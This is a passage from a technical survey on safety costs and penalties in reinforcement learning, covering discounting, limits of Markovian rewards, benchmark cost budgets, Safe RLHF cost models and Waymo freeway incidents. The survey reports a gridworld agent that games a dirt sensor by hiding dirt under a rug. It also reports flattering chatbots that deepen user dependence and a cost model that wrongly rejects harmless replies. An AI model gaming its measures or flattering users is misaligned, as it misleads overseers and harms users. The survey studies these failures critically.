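The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. The *viability kernel* contains every state from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. Some states belong to neither. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot drives along a shelf and breaks if it hits the floor. A robot in mid-air has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, so it is outside both sets.

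The theorem assumes that chance plays no part in what happens, that rewards are bounded, and that failure follows within some maximum number of steps, T, once the system leaves the viability kernel. Any penalty above this threshold is then enough:

p* = G / γᵀ

Here G is an upper limit on what the system could gain by leaving the viability kernel, before the penalty is subtracted. Penalties far above the threshold do not change the optimal policy, because that policy never incurs them.

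The size of the penalty needed also depends on what else the designer rewards. In a simulation by Massiani and colleagues with γ = 0.6, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for settling at a target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 on every step it spent near the target altitude, whatever its speed, they needed a penalty of 111. With too small a penalty, the satellite could earn more reward overall by passing the target too fast to avoid failure afterwards.

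Designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because they would have to know the viability kernel, the time to failure and the value of the worst safe state. They could choose a very large penalty to make sure it is sufficient, but this can make learning numerically unstable and discourage exploration. The proof also assumes an exact solution. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values, because errors in the values of states where failure is unavoidable can then spread to the values of safe states.

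They expect the theorem to extend to random disturbances as long as some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbances are. If every policy carries some risk, they recommend limiting the risk instead. Penalties are unsuitable for a limit above zero because, as the warehouse example showed, safe and unsafe behaviour score the same at the critical fine.

### How delay weakens a penalty

Dividing by γᵀ makes the threshold grow exponentially with delay. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut that is worth 1 now but makes a failure unavoidable k steps later. A penalty p deters the robot only if p × γᵏ is greater than 1. The table gives the smallest such penalty for three discount factors. The last factor has a horizon that matches an eight-hour shift of one-second steps.

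| Steps until failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.999965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.004 |
| 500 | 152 | 1.6 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.7 | 1.04 |
| 28,800 (one shift) | 5 × 10¹²⁵ | 3 × 10¹² | 2.7 |

At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 would deter the robot from causing a failure eight minutes later but not 17 minutes later. No penalty that a computer could sensibly handle would deter it from causing a failure at the end of the shift.

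The harm from discounting depends on the time between the robot's last chance to avoid a failure and the failure itself. If a robot is heading for a wall 1,000 steps away, discounting does little harm, because the robot can brake when it gets close, and by then the penalty is no longer small. Discounting is a problem for actions such as skipping brake maintenance or draining a battery the robot will need to get back, because these make the failure unavoidable long before the damage occurs.

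One remedy is to apply the penalty earlier, when the robot leaves the viability kernel. A penalty just above 1 would then deter the shortcut, however late the failure occurred. Massiani and colleagues similarly advise that when one doomed state leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier one. But this requires someone to identify the states from which failure is unavoidable.

Raising γ also helps, but it can mean that failure needs a much larger penalty. Suppose the robot earns −1 on every step, to encourage it to work quickly, and a failure ends the run. Carrying on forever then scores −100 at γ = 0.99 and about −28,600 at γ = 0.999965. An immediate failure scores better than carrying on unless its penalty is larger than those amounts, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999965 multiplies the penalty needed by almost 300.

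Discounting has a stronger effect on a cost budget. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 100 at step 1,000 adds only 0.004 to the discounted total. With a budget of 1, the robot could incur no cost for the first 459 steps and a cost of 1 on every step after that, for ever, without exceeding the limit. Restarting the budget at regular intervals would catch this behaviour. A budget of zero would also rule it out, but a late cost could raise the discounted total above zero by less than the error in the estimate.

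### Costs without a discount

The difficulty is worse when crashes happen by chance, because a larger penalty may not help at all. Suppose route A has a 10% chance of a crash on the first step and is safe afterwards, while route B has a one in 10,000 chance of a crash on every step. A robot that uses route B forever is certain to crash, on average after less than three hours of one-second steps. But at γ = 0.99, with a penalty of 1 for the first crash, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1 for route A and 0.0099 for route B. Making the penalty a million times larger multiplies both figures by a million, so route B still scores better.

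With γ = 0.99999, the cost of route B rises to 0.91 and the ranking is correct. But if route B's crash rate were one in 100 million per step, its discounted cost would be about 0.001 and it would again look safer than route A. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. If designers do not know the probabilities in advance, they cannot choose a reward and a discount factor below 1 that always select the policy most likely to stay safe forever, even if the reward depends on everything that has happened so far.

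If only costs during the robot's working life matter, the designer can stop discounting them by setting γ = 1 and adding them up over a fixed number of steps. The best policy may then depend on how much time is left, so the robot needs a clock. The sum also leaves out harm that occurs after the last step, so maintaining a brake that would otherwise fail the next day does not lower the total.

For runs with no fixed end, designers sometimes use the average cost per step. A plain average measures safety poorly because any finite number of accidents averages out to zero over an endless run. Alur and colleagues fix this by adding one bit of memory that records whether a failure has occurred. The system earns 1 on every step until the first failure and 0 afterwards, so its expected long-run average equals the probability that it never fails. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic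 Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses an average reward with a constraint for the related task of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states.

This states the requirement correctly but makes it much harder to learn. A robot that repeats an action for ever stays safe with probability 1 if the action can never cause a crash, but with probability 0 if each repetition has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. No test of reasonable length could distinguish the two cases. For this reason, Alur and colleagues prove, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal safety policy with a limit on its mistakes that depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Such algorithms exist for discounted sums, because discounting gives the distant future so little weight that a tiny error about the probabilities changes the result only slightly.

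Learning is still possible in a weaker sense. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses no rewards and directly estimates the probability of reaching a set of states. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that no possible event has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and gathers enough samples to plan on that assumption. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. However, the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer would not know when the algorithm had reached it.

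Another option is to discount costs more slowly than rewards. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) notes that this is common in practice because staying within the cost limit matters most. With a factor of 0.999 for costs, a cost of 100 at step 1,000 counts as 37 instead of 0.004. But the Lagrangian method can then no longer combine reward and cost into one ordinary discounted sum. There may also be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the robot may have to remember what it has already done.

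### What a single reward can rank

Some safety requirements cannot be expressed by a Markovian reward, even without any delay. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a reward expresses a task if it ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate's first theorem concerns tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward and all with the same discount factor. A single Markovian reward can express such a task only if the desired ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives.

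The warehouse robot from the discussion of budgets shows why a limit on collisions fails this test. Its budget is one collision per hundred shifts.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Rank under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in one block out of three | 36,000 | 1 | Best |
| Always slow | 34,000 | 0 | Second |
| Always fast | 40,000 | 3 | Worst |

Suppose a single reward subtracts the value of w deliveries for each collision. It ranks the mixed policy above the slow one only if w is below 2,000, and the slow policy above the fast one only if w is above 2,000, so no value of w gives both rankings.

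The same theorem rules out a strict priority for safety, in which deliveries are used only to choose between equally safe policies. It also rules out judging each policy by its worst result on any objective, unless the same objective always comes out worst. This second limit affects proposals to protect the worst-off person, such as the worst-case version of the considerate objective.

A defender of single rewards could reply that such orderings are unreasonable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) summarises a result that gives the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can represent preferences over policies. The preferences must satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that delaying two possible futures by the same step multiplies the difference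 in their value by γ.

Strict priority for safety violates the axiom of continuity. Suppose people prefer a delivery with nobody hurt to no delivery, and no delivery to a death. Continuity implies that they would accept some sufficiently small chance of death to get the delivery. Most people accept such risks whenever they order a parcel, so this is a fair objection to strict priority.

The budget violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two policies cannot be better than both. The reply is weaker here because managers may set a budget to avoid deciding how many deliveries a collision is worth.

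Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Their example is a preference for a guaranteed reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total, so that each further unit counts for less. The theorem shows that no Markovian reward can reproduce the effect of that function when γ is at least 0.5. If two such rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, the return of one must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the return of the other, so both lead to the same attitude to risk.

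For example, a manager who thinks ten collisions in one shift are far worse than one in each of ten shifts might set each shift's penalty to the square of its collision count. The first collision in a shift would then add 1, the second 3 and the third 5. A Markovian cost cannot assign different numbers to the first and second collisions unless the state includes a count. The theorem covers all imaginable sequences, so a designer who knew exactly which ones could happen in a given warehouse might find a reward that worked there, but it could fail in another.

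The theorems have an important limit. Skalse and Abate point out that if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a designer can make it optimal by setting the reward to 0 for that action and −1 for every other action. So if a safe policy of this kind exists, it is the unique optimum of some Markovian reward. This is of little use to a designer who does not already know the right action in every state.

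Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This requirement is reasonable but strict, since a reward that ranked two terrible policies in the wrong order would fail it, even though the error might do no harm. They leave for later work the question of how much worse an agent would perform with the best Markovian approximation.

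### Requirements about what could happen

Skalse and Abate's third theorem covers modal requirements. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether the agent meets this requirement depends on how the world would respond to actions the agent may never take.

They represent such a task with a *modal reward*, which depends on the state, the action and the *transition function*, the probabilities of what follows each action in each state. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way, because the designer can work out which states meet the requirement and write the answer into the reward. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal requirement doesn't actually depend on the environment.

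Suppose a robot's emergency stop works by radio. In one warehouse the signal reaches only the north aisle, and in another it reaches only the south. The aisles, the shelves and the robot's actions are the same in both. A reward that penalises the robot for entering the south aisle expresses the requirement that it stay where it can be stopped in the first warehouse, but expresses the opposite in the second. An engineer with a map of the signal could write the right reward for each building, but would have to redo it whenever someone moved a transmitter.

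The theorem therefore does not rule out writing modal requirements as rewards, but someone must first find out what is possible in each environment. Skalse and Abate argue that doing this by hand defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people set tasks in environments they do not fully understand. The work may be manageable for a fixed machine in a fenced cell.

They also give a practical reason to want modal requirements. A simulator may underestimate how often a risky situation leads to an accident. An agent trained to avoid accidents in that simulator could learn to enter such situations, whereas one trained to avoid any state from which an accident could quickly follow would keep a safety margin. The viability kernel is also a modal idea, because it is the set of states from which the system could still avoid failure.

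### People with different discount rates

An objective that serves several people must also deal with their different attitudes to delay. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that no Markovian reward can combine their preferences under some conditions that look mild. Each person's preferences, and the combined preferences, must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the combined preferences must rank them equally. The robot's preferences today about tomorrow's options must also match its preferences when tomorrow comes, a condition called *dynamic consistency*.

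Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, and works through the numbers for one person torn between work and play. We can use the same numbers to see what could go wrong for the couple. Each day the robot can either cook for Bob, who values a day's cooking at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, or repair unsafe wiring for Alice, who values a day's repairs at 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The robot adds their discounted totals together.

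| Plan | Bob's total | Alice's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repair every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cook today, then repair every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Cook for two days, then repair every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot cooks today and plans to start on the wiring tomorrow. But the next day it calculates the same totals, so it cooks again. It never starts the wiring, which is the worst plan in the table. A robot that discounts its costs less than its rewards can put off safety work in the same way, even if it has only one owner.

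The proof relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. After one day, the future is worth half as much in Bob's total and nine-tenths as much in Alice's, and no single discount factor can reproduce both changes. Pitis's solution is to have the robot multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor each day. On the second day, Bob's weight is 0.5 and Alice's is 0.9, so starting the repairs scores 2.70, while cooking once more before starting them scores 2.68. The robot therefore keeps to its plan, and it only has to store one extra number for each person.

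This makes the robot consistent, but it may not be fair. After ten days, Bob's weight is less than 0.3% of Alice's. The person who discounts the future least eventually decides almost everything, and people's first-day preferences permanently determine what happens, even if they later change their minds. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and suggests moving the weights gradually back towards people's current preferences. In a test in which preferences changed over the first ten steps, one version of this rule kept 3.105 of the 3.200 achievable under the first day's preferences, while still adapting to the new ones.

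Pitis also leaves the discount factor of the combined objective open, treating it as a question about values that cannot be answered mathematically. An ordinary weighted sum would work if everyone had the same discount factor, and designers often assume they do without asking anyone.

### Memory, constraints and world models

Many of these results depend on defining the state narrowly, so the simplest reply is to add memory to it. A *reward machine* tracks selected past events and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markovian. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that once the state includes such a memory, an optimal policy needs no other record of the past.

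Memory handles the collision counter and Pitis's changing weights well. It does not remove the effect of delay, because Alur and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that depend on the whole history. It also does not settle a modal requirement, such as that the stop button would work if someone pressed it now. A record of every past step may contain evidence about this, but if nobody has pressed the button lately, the record does not establish whether the button would work.

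The requirement also determines what the agent should keep track of. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a problem with an expected-cost limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses between a risky and a safe action with equal probability. A strict filter would block the risky action. A method that tracks the remaining budget would also reject it, because the run that follows has a cost above 0.5. ProSh, their method, lets the agent divide its risk budget between possible actions, so it can find the mixed policy. But if every run must stay within the limit, rejecting the risky action is correct, as the two simpler methods do.

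The second reply is to use separate constraints, which directly answers the theorem about linear trade-offs. Skalse and Abate cite Shuwa Miura's 2022 proof that constrained Markov decision processes can express strictly more than a single Markovian reward, when a task means separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. They also note that algorithms already exist for constraints, strict priorities and risk aversion. Their theorems are therefore a reason to avoid putting everything into one reward, but not a reason to avoid learning from numbers. However, a constraint on a discounted sum gives late harms as little weight as a discounted penalty does, and a constraint on recorded events still leaves out what could have happened.

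The third reply is to calculate the measure from a model of the world. Relative reachability, attainable utility and human power are all calculated this way, since each depends on what somebody could still achieve. Because the measure changes when the environment does, it can express modal requirements that no fixed reward can. Skalse and Abate sketch a general method of this kind. The agent learns an extra value function for each ability that matters, such as returning to the start, and its reward depends on those values as well as on the state. In one version, the reward for the main task shrinks to zero as the chance of returning falls to zero. They did not build or test the method.

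Such a measure could also help with delay. If the model can identify the point of no return, the designer can apply the penalty there, before discounting reduces it. The penalty would still have to outweigh any gain from the main task. Otherwise the robot could accept an hour without a working stop button in order to make more deliveries.

All of this depends on the model being accurate for actions that the agent has seldom or never tried. For the robot with the radio-controlled stop, the model would have to predict the signal in every aisle, even where nobody has pressed the button. Engineers could improve the model by pressing the button often and in many places, which is easy to do with a warehouse robot. They can't test for an irreversible loss of control this way, because a test that revealed the loss would also have caused it.

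Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their sketch arguably excludes the instruction never to enter a state where the agent could not receive feedback, because feedback involves somebody other than the agent. "Workers can always stop the robot" is a requirement of this kind. It depends on the wiring and on whether a worker can reach the button, knows what it does and is willing to press it. The human power objective could include these conditions because it contains a model of how people behave, but its designers would then have to check predictions about people as well as about radio signals.

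## Whether the costs used in practice track harm

A cost budget protects people only if the cost goes up when they come to harm. Researchers cannot check this in most work on constrained reinforcement learning, because the robots move around simulators that contain no people. They can check it better with language models and driverless cars, by comparing the measure with the actual replies or crashes.

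### What the simulators count

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets simulated robots tasks such as reaching a goal, pushing a box or running. It assigns a cost when a robot touches a pillar, enters a marked hazard zone, crosses a boundary wall, touches or moves a fragile vase, or exceeds a speed limit. In another set of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and the cost is 1 on every step when a finger joint bends outside a set range.

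*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) introduces a much faster benchmark along the same lines, with eight tasks and five types of cost. The harms in the table are natural interpretations of the costs, because nobody in the simulator could get hurt.

| Cost in CRAX | When it goes up | Harm it might stand for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot hits a solid obstacle or enters a marked zone | Collisions | The force of the impact, and anything the robot's load hits |
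| Speed | The robot exceeds its speed limit | More violent impacts | How far over the limit it is, and whether anyone is near |
| Height | A humanoid robot's centre of mass rises too high | Hitting a low ceiling | The position of its head |
| Foot contact | A leg that should stay raised touches the floor | Damage to the leg or the floor | Whether the contact damages anything |
| Boundary | The robot leaves the permitted area | Entering a space where people work | Whether anyone is there |

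Some of these omissions would matter in a real building. In CRAX's pushing task, the cost applies only when the robot itself meets a hazard, so the block can pass through hazards without penalty. A warehouse robot trained with such a cost could keep its body away from workers while pushing a shelf into them.

Tomilin and colleagues set each robot's speed limit according to how fast that type of robot moves when unrestrained. On the easiest level, a one-legged hopping robot incurs a cost above 0.74 metres per second, and a running robot only above 3.21 metres per second. The limits are not based on the speed at which a robot would injure someone.

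Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover the constraints that matter when people and AI systems work together, and that its results may not carry over to complex real settings. Its costs suit its main purpose of comparing algorithms, because an algorithm that cannot keep a simulated robot below a speed limit is unlikely to meet a subtler requirement. But a good score is only evidence that the algorithm can keep a measured cost within its limit, so someone still has to show that the cost tracks harm where the robot will work.

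### A budget of 25

Both benchmarks normally use a budget of 25 per episode, the figure Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym. The same number can represent very different behaviour, because, as Wagner and colleagues note, the scale of the cost depends on the task. Three of CRAX's formulas show how much it can vary:

speed cost = w if the robot is above its limit, otherwise 0

hazard-zone cost = w × max(0, 1 − distance from centre / radius)

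footstep cost = w × max(0, 1 − distance from centre / radius)²

If the weight w is 1 in each formula, a robot uses up its budget after 25 steps above the speed limit, 50 steps halfway between the edge and the centre of a hazard zone, or 100 steps with one foot at the same depth in a zone on a footpath. The formulas don't establish that these are equally dangerous.

The budget may also be too loose to restrict anything. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that an agent trained with no information about costs finished within the budget, so any method would look safe there. The final score also leaves out what happened during training. In a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, three of the four constrained methods they compared exceeded the budget while learning, although all four ended within it.

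Using a Lagrangian method, Tomilin and colleagues found that tightening the budget to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. They point out that a nuclear reactor may tolerate no error, while a car among unpredictable pedestrians cannot be perfectly safe. A benchmark can measure how each budget affects performance, but choosing between budgets requires an estimate of the harm each one allows.

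### A robot that covers the dirt

A designer who discovers that an agent is exploiting a measure can add a cost for the exploit. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and one disposal bin. The robot could pick up one piece at a time and take it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. It could not distinguish a clean square from a covered one, and its reading went up when the robot picked up dirt, even if the dirt never reached the bin.

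Osei first confirmed the fault with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt scored 24, the maximum, but delivered none of the four pieces. One that did the task as intended scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average.

Osei then trained one agent on the sensor's reading for 500 episodes. A second agent trained for 800 episodes with an added cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Each unit of cost reduced the second agent's reward by 2. Both agents learned on a single fixed layout, and the table shows one final run of each.

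| Result | Sensor reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The sensor could not distinguish the two agents, although one had delivered two pieces and the other none. The added cost stopped the second agent from covering dirt. Osei also reports that it stopped abandoning dirt, but its remaining cost of 1 contradicts this. Since the agent no longer covered dirt, that cost can only come from a piece it was still carrying at the end. It had therefore delivered two pieces, kept one and left one on the floor.

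Osei proves that in this gridworld:

rise in the sensor reading = pieces delivered + total cost

Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered, or picked up and never delivered, and the cost counts the last two outcomes. The second agent's figures fit this, since its reading rose from 20 to 23. The first agent's figures do not quite fit, though the proof does not depend on that run. Its reading also ended at 23, but Osei reports a rise of only 2. If the agent was carrying a third piece at the end, both the rise and the cost should be 3.

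The equation also shows why the repair worked, since subtracting the cost from the rise in the reading gives the number of pieces delivered, which is the true objective. The designer could set this cost because they already knew every way to fool the sensor and could detect each one. The repair did not fix the underlying problem, which is that the sensor cannot detect dirt under rugs. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the reading would rise with no cost, and the robot would have the same incentive as before to hide dirt.

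Besides the change in cost, the second agent's training also added 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. So the penalty alone was apparently not enough to teach the robot to deliver dirt.

### Harmless replies that score as unsafe

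Developers of language models usually learn the cost from people's judgements, because nobody can write a rule that recognises every harmful reply. Safe RLHF trains a cost model on comparisons between replies and on labels that mark each reply safe or unsafe, then limits the model's average output. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. For k replies there are k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so ten replies provide ten labels and 45 comparisons. Each comparison pushes up the cost of the reply judged more harmful, even if both are safe. The paper gives an example with five replies in which a safe one ends up with an unsafe score.

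This shows only that the error can happen, since a cost model could rank harmless replies against one another and still score them all as safe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model often made the error. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, a reply that recommended calling a locksmith scored 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A refusal to help someone obtain secrets from government databases scored 0.70, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

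They trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They then generated replies to 1,000 prompts with Safe RLHF's language model and with their own, called CS-RLHF. Experts checked the replies that each cost model classified as safe.

| Source of the replies | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Experts judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
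| Safe RLHF | Original | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Original | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | Replacement | 898 | 842 | 56 |

When the original model passed one of Safe RLHF's replies, the experts agreed 91% of the time, about as often as they did with the replacement. The two models differed mainly in what they rejected. The experts judged at least 714 of Safe RLHF's replies safe, and the original model wrongly rejected at least 628 of those. Developers who used the original model to enforce a budget would train their language model to avoid alarming words, which would also stop it from giving many useful answers.

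The replacement makes fewer mistakes of this kind, but about 9% of the Safe RLHF replies it passed were unsafe, and safety hacking could make such replies more common. The theorem behind the word "certifiable" limits how far the average modelled cost can exceed the threshold, but this limit holds whatever errors the cost model makes, so it does not prevent unsafe replies from passing.

### Who tested the replacement

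Pandit and colleagues ran all the tests in the paper themselves, but some tests rely less than others on materials the team made. One uses XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. On replies from the two language models, the replacement scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to the 0.89 and 0.92 based on human verdicts, while the original scored 0.07 and 0.32. Because another group wrote the prompts, this is good evidence that the replacement depends less on keywords than the original does.

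The results on attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers are weaker evidence. On 120 such prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these counts come from the replacement cost model, which also supplied the training signal for CS-RLHF. The test would therefore miss any kind of harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

Human judges provided a better check. They compared the two systems' replies to 1,172 prompts and found CS-RLHF less harmful on 677 and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. This suggests a real improvement, though a much smaller one than 106 against 22. It doesn't show how much came from the cost model, because the team also changed the training method. A separate group could test the cost model more thoroughly by writing new prompts, having its own experts label the replies, and reporting both the harmful replies the model passed and the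 harmless ones it rejected.

### Learning costs from whole runs

Judging every step of a robot's behaviour takes a lot of work. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, need only one label, safe or unsafe, for each run. Their model learns to estimate the probability that a run is safe and divides it into one factor per step:

probability that the run is safe = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

The cost of step t is −log pₜ. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at one step, pₜ is 0.5 and the cost is 0.69. A step that leaves the estimate unchanged has zero cost. Low and Kumar set the budget at −log 0.9, or about 0.105, aiming for at least 90% of runs to be safe. The method assumes that nothing the robot does later can make an unsafe run safe.

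Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, divide each run into segments. An evaluator, either a person or a program, marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and that label applies to every moment in the segment. The learned cost then treats a combination of situation and action as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

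Learning a cost from labelled segments can penalise the wrong behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot brakes hard mainly when someone steps in front of it, and most segments with hard braking also contain a near miss. The learned cost may then discourage the braking. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, such errors can only make the learned cost too high, so a robot that keeps the learned cost within budget also keeps the true cost within budget. Shorter segments reduce the errors, but the evaluator has to label more of them.

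The proof assumes that the evaluator judges by the true cost. In Low and Kumar's experiments, the labels came from a script that applied the simulator's own rule. Results like these show that a program can recover a rule from correct labels, but not that people would label real runs correctly or that the rule tracks harm.

### What labellers cannot see

Someone watching a video of a warehouse robot can see it strike a person, but can't see a shoulder that starts to hurt two days later or a loose cable that has disabled the stop button. Asking more people to watch the same video would make the labels more consistent but wouldn't add this information.

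Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with language models that give personal advice. People who rate replies usually see one conversation and pick the reply they prefer at the time. Over weeks, many replies that each looked supportive may lead to regret, growing reliance on the model and withdrawal from friends. The ratings also leave out effects on other people, such as a partner whom the user treats worse after reading one-sided advice.

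Anderson and colleagues cite research in which flattering models made users more dependent and less willing to act for the good of others. Some of their other evidence comes from press reports of chatbot conversations that ended in a crisis, which cannot show how common such harm is. They recommend following users over time and measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards users' own goals. This would catch some delayed harms, but the results would take time, and it is hard to work out which reply contributed to an outcome weeks later.

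### Driverless cars and closed lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, can count injuries directly. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company had recorded more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists (Waymo, 2026). These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so the company cannot improve them by blaming other drivers.

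In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events did not raise the injury count.

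Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes 13 earlier cases in which cars entered closed construction areas on highways. Waymo suspended highway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the regulator found that cars kept entering construction zones. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions other problems with flooded roads, school buses and traffic signals without power.

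The crash figures and the restriction can both be justified. A crash rate measures past harm, while the regulator was concerned with harm that could happen next. Road workers in a closed lane rely on traffic staying out of it. Three entries without an injury are very weak evidence about the risk, because even if each had an even chance of hurting someone, there would be a one-in-eight chance of no injuries.

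The crash figures may also be a poor measure of freeway safety. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and the reported miles end in June 2026, before the latest incidents. The average crash rate over all roads can stay low while one type of road becomes dangerous. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the miles come from versions no longer in use.

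The rarest outcomes are the hardest to compare. Waymo puts the 95% reduction at 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers over the same distance and about three for Waymo. The difference is large enough to be convincing, but a few more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). There is still evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the roads they have mostly used, but because of these limits a regulator might want to count entries into closed lanes as well as crashes.

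### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set out the idea in 1955, held that no single result establishes a measure's validity, and that researchers have to work out what a valid measure should be related to and then check those relationships.

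A researcher could start to check the warehouse robot's collision count by listing the ways people get hurt and seeing which ones the count covers. If the count is valid, it should agree with other evidence of danger, such as workers' reports of near misses, and predict injuries in warehouses that weren't used to design it. It also should not mainly reflect something else, such as how long the robot drives. A robot that spends half its shift charging will have fewer collisions, so the researcher would need to compare collisions per hour of driving.

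Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence that a cost tracks harm. Tomilin and colleagues compared how agents learn the same speed-limit task in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. A close match would show that one simulator reproduces the other, but both could share a cost that has little to do with injuries.

Reviews of AI benchmarks have found similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, found that the choice of tasks and scores often undermined the conclusions people drew from them. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could appear to make a model safer just by making it more capable. More capable models may really avoid some mistakes, so the correlation does not prove that a benchmark is invalid, but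 it leaves open whether the score measures anything about safety beyond the effects of capability.

Evidence about one part of a system may also not apply to the whole. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system safe. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path and then has too little time to stop. They separate evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about its plans, behaviour and results in use. A researcher would need evidence at each of these levels for a measure that a robot calculates from its own predictions, such as human power.

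A cost that developers train on must also still track harm after training has pushed the cost down, a test that a questionnaire normally does not have to pass. Validation on ordinary behaviour cannot establish that the cost will do so, as the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues showed.

### When a partial measure still helps

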